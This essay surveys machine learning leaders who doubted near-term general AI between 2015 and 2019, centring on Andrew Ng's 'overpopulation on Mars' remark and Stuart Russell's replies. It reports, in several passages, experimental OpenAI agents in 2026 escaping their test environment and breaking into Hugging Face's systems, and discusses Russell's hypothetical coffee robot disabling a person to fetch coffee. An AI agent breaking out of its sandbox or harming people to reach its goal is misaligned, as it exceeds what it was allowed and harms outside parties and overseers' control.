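# Machine learning leaders who dismissed near-term general AI, 2015 to 2019

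## Who doubted near-term general AI, and what they doubted

Between 2015 and 2019, many well-known researchers in machine learning and robotics said publicly that human-level artificial intelligence was a long way off. Some thought it would take decades, or even centuries. Others gave no date but argued that existing methods would not achieve it, or that the boom around those methods was about to end. They were often responding to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had warned in 2014 and 2015 that AI might threaten humanity.

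"General AI", or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. "Human-level AI" means nearly the same thing, and speakers of the period used both terms loosely. Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with 23 prominent people in the field, defined AGI as "a true thinking machine" and gave HAL from *2001* and C-3PO from *Star Wars* as examples. That definition is good enough for conversation but too vague for scoring forecasts.

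### The technology behind the excitement

Most of the excitement was about deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. The hard part is finding weights that let the network, for example, take in the pixels of a photograph and output the answer "cat".

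Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor who also worked at Google and did much to develop the technique, explained the usual solution, backpropagation, to Ford by first describing a worse one. The worse method starts with random weights, changes one slightly, checks on some examples whether the network does better, keeps the change if it does, and goes on to the next weight. This works, but very slowly. Backpropagation sends the error in the output backward through the layers and computes for every weight at once whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the error. Hinton said this is a billion times faster for a network with a billion weights.

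To compute an error, the algorithm needs a right answer. In supervised learning, people provide that answer by labelling every training picture, for example as "dog" or "no dog". Ford estimated that supervised learning accounted for perhaps 95 percent of practical applications in 2018. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the answers. The program tries actions, receives a reward when it succeeds, and gradually repeats rewarded actions more often. This works much better in games, where a program can practise as many times as needed, than in the physical world. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, told Ford that a car trained this way would have to go off a cliff 10,000 times before it learned how not to.

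Two results did a lot to raise expectations. In 2012 two of Hinton's students entered a neural network in a contest for recognising objects in photographs from a collection called ImageNet. The network had 60 million weights and was trained on roughly a million images in about a thousand categories, according to Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning*, a critical appraisal of the technique from January 2018. Earlier entrants had improved on one another by small steps. The students' network beat the next best entry by more than 40 percent, according to a 2019 article from The Verge that MacSurfer carried. Hinton recalled that most specialists in computer vision had until then thought it unrealistic to expect a network to learn all its weights from inputs and outputs, and had believed that people would have to build in a great deal of knowledge by hand. He said they had all switched within two years.

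In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in a match that made headlines. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by practising. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* reported that companies were competing for people with doctorates in deep learning, and that by some counts most professors in the field had left universities for industry.

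But both successes came under fixed conditions. ImageNet had a set list of categories, and the rules of Go never change. Marcus stressed this point, which is close to the centre of the dispute. An optimist could point out that one family of techniques had now worked on images, speech, translation and games, and could expect it to keep spreading to new tasks. A sceptic could reply that these were all well-defined problems with plenty of data or unlimited practice, unlike most problems in life.

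### The doubters and their posts

Several of the doubters ran the laboratories that produced the boom. Andrew Ng founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning project, and co-founded the online teaching company Coursera before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in May 2014 (*Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu*, 2016). LeCun, who invented the convolutional network that most image recognition relied on, became Facebook's director of AI research in late 2013 and stayed part-time at New York University (*Yann LeCun*, Simons Foundation). He became Facebook's chief AI scientist in 2018. Oren Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. TechTalks' *Architects of Intelligence* (2019), a review of Ford's book, names him and Marcus as the two interviewees who went deepest into what deep learning could not yet do.

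Other critics came from neighbouring disciplines. Rodney Brooks was an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT who had directed its main AI laboratory and founded the company Rethink Robotics, according to Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*. Marcus was a psychologist at New York University who studied how children learn language and had started an AI company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, largely for bringing probability into AI, and had gone on to work on the mathematics of cause and effect.

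François Chollet and Filip Piekniewski fit neither description. Chollet worked at Google and had written Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, so he was criticising a technology he had helped to spread. Piekniewski was much less known than the rest. Data Science at Home's *Get ready for AI winter* (2018) introduced him as a computer vision researcher at Koh Young Research America. He is included here because of a single blog post from May 2018, which by his own count drew well over 100,000 views.

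These people disagreed with one another. LeCun told Ford that he had debated Marcus that day, and complained that Marcus criticized deep learning in his writing without contributing to it. He considered Etzioni's view "considerably milder". Ng had written that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Marcus quoted that sentence as an example of the overpromising that gets a field into trouble, and Piekniewski called Ng's claims "outrageous".

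When Ford's book came out, Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* reported that few of his interviewees expected deep learning alone to reach humanlike intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, stood out for expecting human-level AI by 2029.

### Four claims that people ran together

One reason the doubters could disagree so sharply with each other is that "AI scepticism" covered at least four claims:

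- The distance claim: general AI is far off.
- The prematurity claim: it is too early to work on the dangers of general AI.
- The method claim: deep learning alone will not reach general AI.
- The winter claim: enthusiasm and funding for AI will collapse, as they had in earlier "AI winters".

None of these doubts implies the others, and different evidence bears on each. They are easy to confuse because they are similar in tone and because people who held one often held another.

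LeCun is the clearest case of someone who thought general AI was far off but didn't share the gloomier doubts about the field. In April 2017 he told Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, that researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence, and a year later he told Ford that AGI "might take 50 years, it might take 100 years". He still thought the field was on the right road. The blogger pbokelly (2018), in *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense*, quotes a Wired article in which LeCun concedes that deep learning needs too much data, can't reason and lacks common sense, but maintains that, properly crafted, it can provide the answer. CNN Business' *Facebook's Top AI Scientist Says It's 'Dust' Without Deep Learning* (2018) reported his December 2018 remark that Facebook would be "dust" without deep learning. The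 remark indirectly rejects the claim that a winter was coming, since a company is unlikely to stop funding something it can't run without. Piekniewski did count LeCun among those who had warned of a winter, but a warning about overexcitement is much weaker than a forecast of collapse.

The distance claim is the easiest of the four to test in principle, because one can check whether general AI arrived before the stated date. A forecast must include a date, a definition and preferably a probability to be scored. Ford's question to his interviewees at least had the right form, since it asked in what year human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Kurzweil's answer of 2029 and Brooks's of 2200 are both usable. "Decades away" is much less usable, because it is compatible with both 2040 and 2100. In the meantime there is only indirect evidence, chiefly whether and how quickly machines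 have acquired the abilities that a doubter named as missing. LeCun, for example, thought that machines would first have to learn how the world works by observation, as babies do, and that such a breakthrough would probably need ten years to be found and to have consequences.

Ng is the best-known proponent of the claim that fears about AI were premature, having compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2017 he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that talk of evil AI was distracting people from a much more serious issue, the jobs that AI software would displace. He expected the technology to upend the labour market, so he was not predicting that its funding would dry up.

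Ng called concern premature because general AI was far off, but that claim can also be defended on other grounds. In October 2019 LeCun argued with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, about a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee (The Next Web, 2019). Russell argued that if a person might get in the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person, then pressing the button is part of the best plan for getting the coffee, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct. LeCun gave five reasons for disagreeing. They were arguing about whether such a machine would be dangerous, which hardly depends on when it arrives. Someone can also accept that general AI is fifty years off and still want to start safety work now, if making it safe might take forty.

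Ng's claim that safety research was premature is a judgement about where effort is well spent, so it depends on whether early work turned out to be useful, and a date alone can't settle it. He would have a stronger case if safety research from the 2010s proved irrelevant to the systems that engineers eventually built. Evidence against him would include the feared behaviour showing up in real systems before anyone knew how to prevent it, or later engineers needing the early research.

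Doubts about deep learning as a route to general AI did not always come with an estimate of how far away it was. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, told Ford that neural networks were here to stay but were "not enough to get us to AGI". He refused to give a date because he thought nobody had a clue, and said only that it wouldn't happen in the next few years. Marcus made a similar argument at greater length in a 2018 paper. He put no year on general AI and explicitly declined to abandon deep learning, which he wanted to keep as one tool among many. He did raise the possibility that hype might bring on an AI winter if driverless cars and chatbots disappointed their backers.

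A general AI built with deep learning and nothing else of importance would refute the method claim, that deep learning alone would not be enough for general AI. A long stall that ended only when researchers added something different in kind, such as explicit rules for manipulating symbols, would support it. But "alone" is hard to define. A convolutional network already has a built-in assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture, and LeCun told Ford that everybody agreed on the need for some structure of this sort. If a deep network with a few such additions succeeded, both sides could claim to have been right. Narrower tests are more informative. Marcus listed questions that any adult can answer without training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and took them as a sign that AI would need entirely different sorts of tools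 alongside deep learning. A network that reliably answered such questions without those tools would remove that support for his claim but would not refute it.

People still argue for versions of this view. At Brown University in April 2026, LeCun called it "complete BS" that large language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, would reach human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026). His claim was narrower than Marcus's in 2018, because it concerned one way of using deep learning. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, had just raised more than $1 billion to build his alternative, systems that learn a model of the world.

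Piekniewski, more than anyone else on the list, predicted an AI winter. In *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), he compared predicting a winter to predicting a stock market crash, because both are almost certain to happen at some point but impossible to time. He also doubted that deep learning was the right paradigm, but he gave no date for general AI and said he had no idea what would follow the winter.

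An AI winter would be weak evidence about whether a method works. Neural networks had already been through one. LeCun recalled that from the mid-1990s to the early or mid-2000s, it was impossible to publish research on them because the community had lost interest. A neural network then won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012.

The evidence for or against an AI winter is money and attention, measured by venture investment, corporate laboratory budgets, hiring and conference attendance. In 2019 some observers took Alphabet's disclosure that DeepMind had cost it $570 million as a bad sign. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from Ng's teaching company DeepLearning.AI, answered that AI was generating significant revenue and that there was little sign of a winter. Figures like these could refute a forecast with a deadline, but Piekniewski set none beyond "perhaps sooner rather than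 later". In a follow-up post, *AI winter addendum* (2018), he added that the hype was still "doing very well" but was cracking under the surface, so by that account even a year of record investment would not have counted against his forecast.

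## The comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Ng made his Mars comparison repeatedly between 2015 and 2017, in varying words. People mostly quote a short version that leaves out his reasoning.

### How the remark changed

Ng gave the earliest and fullest version discussed here in an interview with the news site Fusion, now archived as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Siegel (2015) linked to the article from the site Robohub on 27 February 2015, so the interview took place by then. Ng told Fusion that he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said overpopulation might be a pressing problem there hundreds of years from now, once people had colonised Mars, but it was "just not productive" to work on it yet. He said evil AI might be hundreds or maybe thousands of years away, but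 that he didn't know.

A second version from 2015 probably comes from a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia. The Next Platform's *Nine of the world’s fastest GPU supercomputers* lists Ng among the keynote speakers, and BabelTechReviews' *Nvidia’s GTC 2015 Wrap-Up* (2015) gives the dates as 16 to 20 March, in San Jose. The blogger Montgomery (2023), in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, quotes the remark and gives the year but not the occasion. In this version, Ng began with "a big difference between intelligence and sentience" and allowed that there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future", without the first version's reference to hundreds of years.

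The slogan dates from 9 March 2016, when Ng spoke at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco. Higginbotham (2016) quotes him in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He also said he didn't object to people starting committees to study the matter, but didn't want to be on one.

Ng made the comparison at least twice more while at Baidu. In a Quora answer (*Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*), he applied it to the worry about "evil superintelligence" and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" In a talk that the Stanford Graduate School of Business reported in March 2017, he softened the comparison with the words "a little bit like".

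By then other people were using the line for their own purposes. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out", without giving the occasion, and contrasts it with an open letter in which 116 technology figures asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The contrast is a poor fit, because Ng was talking about software that turns on people unbidden, whereas engineers build autonomous weapons to kill. That summer, *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* (Rahtz, 2017) pointed out that automated sentry guns already stood on the border between North and South Korea. The phrase "killer robots" covers both rogue software and weapons built to kill, and a reader of the short version can't tell which Ng meant.

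### The argument in the remark

Taken together, the versions contain an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Dangerous AI is a very long way off.
2. Nobody can do anything useful about it yet.
3. Attention to it comes at the expense of nearer harms, above all lost jobs.
4. So people should not work on it now.

Ng never laid the argument out in steps, and his conclusions varied in strength. In the Fusion interview he was explaining why he personally didn't work on the problem, and his remark about committees left others free to work on it. A personal choice to build speech recognition instead needs little argument. On Quora he went much further and wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". That is a claim about what society should spend money on, and it depends on all three premises.

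### How far away the danger was

The Fusion interviewer asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He pointed out that machine translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

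This was a good reason to think the methods of 2015 lacked something, but it gave little indication of how long the missing part would take to find. The interviewer noted that Ng hadn't answered the question. On Quora, Ng wrote that everyone in his group hoped for a breakthrough but none of them could predict when one would come. That is hard to reconcile with putting the danger centuries away, because a breakthrough nobody can predict might also come early. Russell, who argued with LeCun about the coffee robot, liked to cite a case from physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction.

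Eleven years is too short a time to test Ng's estimate of "hundreds of years". The estimate was also for AI that turns evil or becomes sentient, to which he saw no clear path, and he gave no date for human-level AI as such. But the first decade has not gone as his estimate would suggest. GPT-2, the best language model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten, as Bengio (2023) told US senators in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*. In 2026 a group of experimental OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in led to a Senate investigation, according to *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026), an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español.

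Whether the break-in counts against Ng depends on what he meant by "evil". It isn't evidence of malice or sentience, but most people who worried about AI were worried about something else. In a March 2015 forum discussion, OphilaDros's *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one commenter objected that AIs don't turn evil, and that the problem is the difference between what programmers write and what they value. By that standard, software that escapes its test environment and attacks an outside company is a mild case of the problem, and it arrived centuries earlier than Ng guessed.

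### Why the date does not settle it

Russell answered that even if Ng was right about how far off general AI was, people also needed to consider how long it would take to prepare. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article based on his book *Human Compatible*, he asked readers to imagine that astronomers had found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. He argued that people would start working on a solution at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take.

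Russell then argued that the joke is persuasive partly because nobody is about to send billions of people to Mars, so overpopulation there could only follow a long series of steps that people may never take. With AI, he wrote, the world was already putting enormous scientific and technical resources into the work and very little thought into what would happen if it succeeded. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no consideration of what people would breathe, drink or eat once they got there.

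It is a good reply, but Ng could have answered it. Astronomers who find an asteroid know its size and path, so engineers can start designing something to deflect it, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what a general AI would look like inside. And no space agency would launch a crew without air, because the ship would be useless. Perhaps the people building AI will likewise fix a machine that ignores its owner's wishes as part of making it work, because such a machine is a bad product. Russell did not think this would happen by itself. He blamed the standard way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective and let it optimise. People cannot write down everything they care about, so a more capable machine built this way pursues the wrong objective more effectively.

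None of this required Russell to think that general AI was close. He wrote that there were "probably decades" in which to plan. Rahtz, an AI student in Zürich, complained that critics kept missing this. For instance, a group advising the US Defense Department had dismissed the existential threat because it saw no sign of a revolution in general AI. Rahtz also thought general AI was very far off, but considered the stakes high enough to prepare anyway. Allan Dafoe and Russell made the same argument about risks more than 25 years away in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review.

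### A worked example

Uncertainty about the date also matters. In the 2015 forum discussion, a commenter wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that worked on AI risk, thought nobody could be confident of having enough time, though it was not confident that general AI would come soon.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2015 general AI had a 5 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. Suppose also that if it came that early it would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that starting safety research at once would cut this to 8 percent. The research would then lower the overall risk by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. With about eight billion people in the world, that comes to 8 million deaths avoided on average. A hundred researchers paid $200,000 a year for ten years would cost $200 million, or $25 per death avoided. If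 the chance of early arrival were 0.1 percent, the cost would rise to $1,250 per death avoided, which is still very cheap. Someone who was 99.9 percent sure that general AI was more than twenty years away could therefore still want the research to start at once.

Ng's best answer would be to dispute the drop from 10 percent to 8. If research done in 2015 has no bearing on the machines eventually built, both the drop and the product are zero. He could add that the same money would buy more later, when researchers can experiment on the actual machines.

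He could also distrust the whole method, because even a tiny probability, multiplied by a large enough disaster, will justify nearly anything. The philosopher Don Howard made a version of this objection in *Apocalyptomania*. Howard argued that every innovation carries some tiny risk of a cataclysm, so a rule of never going ahead when annihilation is possible would be absurd. His objection does not apply to the example, which weighs a cost against a benefit and does not require anyone to stop building AI. But the wider worry remains, because one could invent similar numbers for all sorts of far-fetched dangers, so the 5 percent and the 10 percent need support from outside the calculation.

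### Whether the worry crowded out nearer harms

Ng saw unemployment as a nearer harm. At Structure Data he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". He raised the idea of a basic income, doubted that the United States was ready for one, and suggested paying people to study instead.

He gave no figures to show that talk of killer robots had reduced the effort going into any of this. Rahtz looked at the same two problems in 2017 and reached the opposite conclusion. He had expected to find that unemployment was the most urgent issue, but he came to think that automation would be gradual, because getting a system to work 99 percent of the time is much easier than getting it to 99.9999 percent. He also noted that unemployment was already receiving plenty of attention. He was worried that ridicule had made research on AI risk look silly, which would put people off joining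 a field already short of talent and might turn other AI researchers against it.

Ng's premise is more plausible for politicians than for researchers. A hundred computer scientists working on AI safety would not otherwise have been designing retraining schemes. But legislatures have limited time, and Ng later complained that Congress and the White House had limited bandwidth for AI. Lawmakers can still address both kinds of risk. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, points out that a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act covers both the practical risks that Ng wants governments to put first and the loss of control that he dismisses.

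### What Ng has said since

Ng still rejects the danger, but he now relies much less on the argument that it is far off. In 2023, when a public statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, he replied that he didn't get it and saw no "meaningful risk", according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. That October he accused large technology companies of stoking fear of AI so that they wouldn't have to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and use. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Musk replied that the risk lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage".

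Ng made his fullest case in December 2023, at a Senate forum where Bengio and Russell also submitted statements. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* estimates the chance that AI would take over and wipe out humanity within a hundred years. First, a leading AI system would have to adopt a goal that involved killing everyone (less than 0.1 percent). Then the other leading systems would have to fail to notice or stop it (less than 1 percent). Finally, the first system would have to gain the means, such as nuclear weapons (less than 1 percent). Multiplying these upper limits gives one in 10 million.

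Ng offered the calculation to illustrate a method and admitted that its assumptions were debatable. The second figure looks the most doubtful. Multiplying the figures is correct only if each is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Companies train their leading systems in similar ways, so a flaw that made one system go wrong might well be present in the others, which would then be poor protection against it. Changing only that figure, from 1 percent to 50 percent, raises the result to one in 200,000.

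Early research could still be justified even if the risk were one in 10 million. Among eight billion people, that risk amounts to 800 deaths on average. A $200 million programme that removed a fifth of it, as in the example above, would avoid 160 deaths at $1.25 million each. A malaria charity can save lives for far less, but US regulators accept safety rules that cost more per life saved. So the disagreement comes back to whether the research would achieve anything.

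In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a New Year letter in his company's newsletter, Ng (2026) called AGI "a term of hype" and proposed a new test for it. Blockchain.News' *Andrew Ng Proposes Turing-AGI Test in 2026* (2026) explains that a computer or a skilled person gets several days of real work on a machine with internet access, and the computer passes if it does as well as the person. The test is more useful than anything Ng said about general AI in 2015, because a system could clearly pass or fail it.

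Ng's tone about the danger has varied more than his opinion. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, attributes warnings of extinction partly to the incentives of the people who give them. In March 2026, he wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respected the honesty of people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Ng told Bloomberg TV that such warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He also said that the industry was stoking fear to get publicity and shape regulation. Constantin's outlet had investigated the wave of posts that followed the resignation and found people imitating one another, with no sign of a coordinated campaign.

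In October 2026 Ng told a podcast from The Economist that he saw no significant existential risk from AI, RT en Español reported. He described the Hugging Face break-in as an engineering problem and argued that AI gets safer with each problem people find, much as commercial aviation did. This comparison is better than the one with overpopulation on Mars because people can observe the process it describes. But aviation became safe because investigators could study each crash and the rest of the world survived it. Ng's critics fear a first serious failure that people cannot recover from, and the record of aircraft accidents has no bearing on that risk.

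### Could anyone have done useful work in 2015?

A commenter in the 2015 forum discussion had looked into the subject and still thought Ng's statement "I don't know how to productively work on that" seemed accurate, in the ordinary sense of "productive." Researchers had no agreed problem on which they could expect steady results, though slow and uncertain work might still have been worth doing.

Useful work appeared fairly soon. By 2017 Rahtz could name a concrete idea, that a system learning what people want should keep track of how unsure it is about their goals. In the same year safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on human judgements, without anyone having to write down the goal. People compare pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and say which is better. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to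 behave in ways that the second network scores highly. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT.

Ng's statement to the Senate relies on work of this kind. He put the chance of a leading system going rogue below 0.1 percent, partly because, he said, current systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm, and were very good at avoiding accidental harm. They behave that way largely because researchers trained them to. In 2016 he had merely not objected to committees, but in the statement he asked Congress to pay government agencies to write realistic disaster scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and estimate their odds.

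The training method appeared two years after the Fusion interview and was in use in ChatGPT five years after that, which contradicts the claim that nothing productive could be done. Ng could reply that the successful research supports him because it used neural networks that already existed, as one would expect if safety improves along with the technology. A company that wanted a usable chatbot might also have invented the same method for commercial reasons a few years later. And the method has not solved the problem, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company in 2026. These are reasons to doubt how much the early work achieved.

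## What leaders in industry and universities said about the date

Ng's "hundreds of years" was among the longest estimates that people in senior posts gave in public. Most who gave a figure said "decades". Several people often quoted as doubters gave no date, and a few researchers of equal standing expected human-level AI much sooner.

### Google, DeepMind and Facebook

John Giannandrea ran Google's search division and had earlier run the company's AI work. At Google's developer conference on 20 May 2016, he talked about "superintelligence", which he described as when "AI begets more AI". "I think it's a concern that's decades and decades away," he said, according to *Scary-smart AI is still 'decades and decades' away, Google says* (2016). He added that a small number of researchers were working on the subject and that Google supported them.

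Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke at the Disrupt London conference that December. Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), whose title wrongly calls him the CEO, reports his view that general AI was at least a couple of decades away. Two months earlier, Vanian (2016) had reported that Suleyman thought machines were decades away from replacing human workers on a large scale. That is a different milestone, since general AI could exist for years before employers reorganised around it. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, had predicted by 2015 that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s and that many people wouldn't accept that it had happened.

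Greg Corrado, who co-founded Google Brain, gave no date. Asked whether general AI was close, he answered, "I really don't think so," and called image recognition "a tiny sliver" of what goes into intelligence (The Next Web, 2018). LeCun also thought general AI was far off, saying "decades" in 2017 and "50 years" or "100 years" in 2018. In Vodrahalli's notes from a November 2017 lecture, *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI* (2017), LeCun explained what machines still lacked but gave no date.

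Other professors were more open to an early date. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, told a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015 that there was "certainly a significant chance within all of our expected lifetimes" of human-level AI. Andrew Davison, professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that superhuman AI might come in "perhaps the next 20–30 years". David McAllester, a machine learning researcher in Chicago, preferred the estimate of between five and five hundred years that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", used to give. Given that uncertainty, McAllester thought it prudent to start thinking about how to make such machines friendly.

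In the best-known quarrel of the period, between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, neither man gave a date for general AI. In the summer of 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that he kept "sounding the alarm bell", but that people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street. On 23 July Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, answered questions in a live broadcast and said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". Two days later Musk wrote on Twitter that he had discussed the subject with Zuckerberg and that "His understanding of the subject is limited." The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017) reports both sides. Zuckerberg then mentioned a Facebook AI paper that had just won a prize at a computer vision conference, and Fortune (2017) took this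 as a hint that he understood the subject well enough.

ITPro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI* reports Zuckerberg's one forecast, that AI would deliver "so many improvements in the quality of our lives" in the next five to ten years. That is consistent with general AI arriving soon or centuries later. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) reports that in 2024 he said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, and without a definition it would be hard to say when AGI will arrive.

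### One question, eight answers

In June 2017 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked a group of technologists and writers, "When will we have computers as capable as the brain?" Their answers, printed in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, ranged from "soon" to "many hundred years". Much of that range comes from respondents interpreting the question differently.

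| Who | Answer | What the answer was about |
|---|---|---|
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA | "Soon" | The raw computing power of a brain in a cheap device |
| Ray Kurzweil, co-founder of Singularity University | By 2029 | Matching people in the areas where they were still ahead |
| Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* | "A small number of decades seems credible" | Human-level AI, with great uncertainty in both directions |
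| Gary Marcus, New York University | 20 to 50 years | Reading, and reasoning about new situations, as fluently as people |
| Martine Rothblatt, founder of the transhumanist Terasem Movement | "In the 21st century" | The question as asked |
| Robin Hanson, author of *The Age of Em* | About a century, or two to four centuries | With brain emulation (copying a brain into software), or without it |
| Rodney Brooks, Rethink Robotics | "Well over 100 years", maybe "many hundred" | Machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as people |
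| Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM Watson | Perhaps "a long time" | Traits such as caring, empathy and innovation |

Schmidhuber supported his "soon" by saying that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. Over the 75 years since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer, that makes fifteen tenfold steps, or a million billion times more computing for the same money. At that rate, going from the power of one brain to that of ten billion brains would take ten more steps, or fifty years. This calculation covers only the price of hardware. Bostrom also expected hardware to catch up fairly quickly, but he said that progress in the algorithms needed to make use of it was harder to predict.

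Brooks added the word "conscious" to the question before answering it. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so a sceptic could still call his forecast correct even if machines did every job. But the added word doesn't fully explain the gap between him and Kurzweil. The following year, when Ford asked him about Kurzweil's date, Brooks called it "nonsense" and said that machines would be only as smart as a mouse by 2029, according to Axios.

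Marcus gave the most useful of the eight answers, because he specified an ability and a range of dates, 2037 to 2067. Doubters and the people they argued with sometimes gave similar dates. Marcus's range overlaps with Bostrom's, even though Marcus thought current techniques were too weak for hard problems in language and common sense, and Bostrom had written a famous book about the dangers of superintelligence.

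### How much "decades away" rules out

Giannandrea's remark of May 2016 is a typical example. "Decades" means at least two, so the earliest date it allows is 2036. It sets no clear latest date, and even 2100 would fit. By December 2026, only the early arrival of a superintelligence could have proved him wrong, and the phrase "AI begets more AI" sets no threshold for deciding when that has happened. Ten years without one would not prove him right, because someone who expected it in 2030 would also have predicted none by 2026. So nobody can confirm or refute the forecast today.

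"Decades away" also leaves out the probability that general AI will arrive sooner. Suppose two speakers in 2016 both had a best guess of 2050, but one saw a 20 percent chance of general AI by 2030 and the other a 1 percent chance. Both would tell an interviewer that it was "decades away". If it arrived in 2029, the first speaker would have given arrival by 2030 twenty times the chance that the second did.

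A forecast of "decades" also moves later each time someone repeats it. Anyone who said "decades" in 2016 and says it again in 2026 has moved the earliest date from 2036 to 2046, perhaps without noticing. Ng thinks AGI is decades away, according to Fast Company Middle East, whereas Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it in 2030, give or take a year. Hassabis's forecast will be easy to score by the end of 2031, if people can agree on what counts as AGI.

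Saying "not soon" commits a speaker to even less. In October 2016, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* paraphrased Etzioni as saying that AI had "a long way to go" before people should worry about handing the world over to it. That view is compatible with general AI arriving in 2030 or never arriving at all.

A prediction of "centuries" is much bolder. Taken literally in 2016, it meant no earlier than 2216, so general AI at any point in the twenty-first century would refute it. But speakers usually hedged it. BioEdge reported that one researcher who answered Etzioni's 2016 poll commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never." "Most likely" can mean any probability above 50 percent, which leaves room for a 40 percent chance that general AI arrives sooner. Ng also hedged, with "maybe" and "I don't know".

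The date implied by "not in my lifetime" depends on the speaker's age. A 65-year-old professor who said it in 2016 might have meant not before 2040, and a 25-year-old student not before 2075 or so. Brooks told IEEE Spectrum that human-level machines would not come in "our lifetimes, not even in Ray Kurzweil's lifetime", and expected Kurzweil to die "within just a few decades". That alone would rule out little beyond the 2040s, but in the next sentence Brooks gave his actual forecast of "well over 100 years".

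None of the leaders quoted here said "never", although a quarter of those who answered Etzioni's poll chose it, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Waiting can't confirm that forecast, though a single machine would refute it. The poll's longest dated option was "more than 25 years", which Etzioni described as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell objected in MIT Technology Review that by this logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Many people who were students in 2016 will still be working in 2041, 25 years after the poll.

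### Etzioni on autonomy and generality

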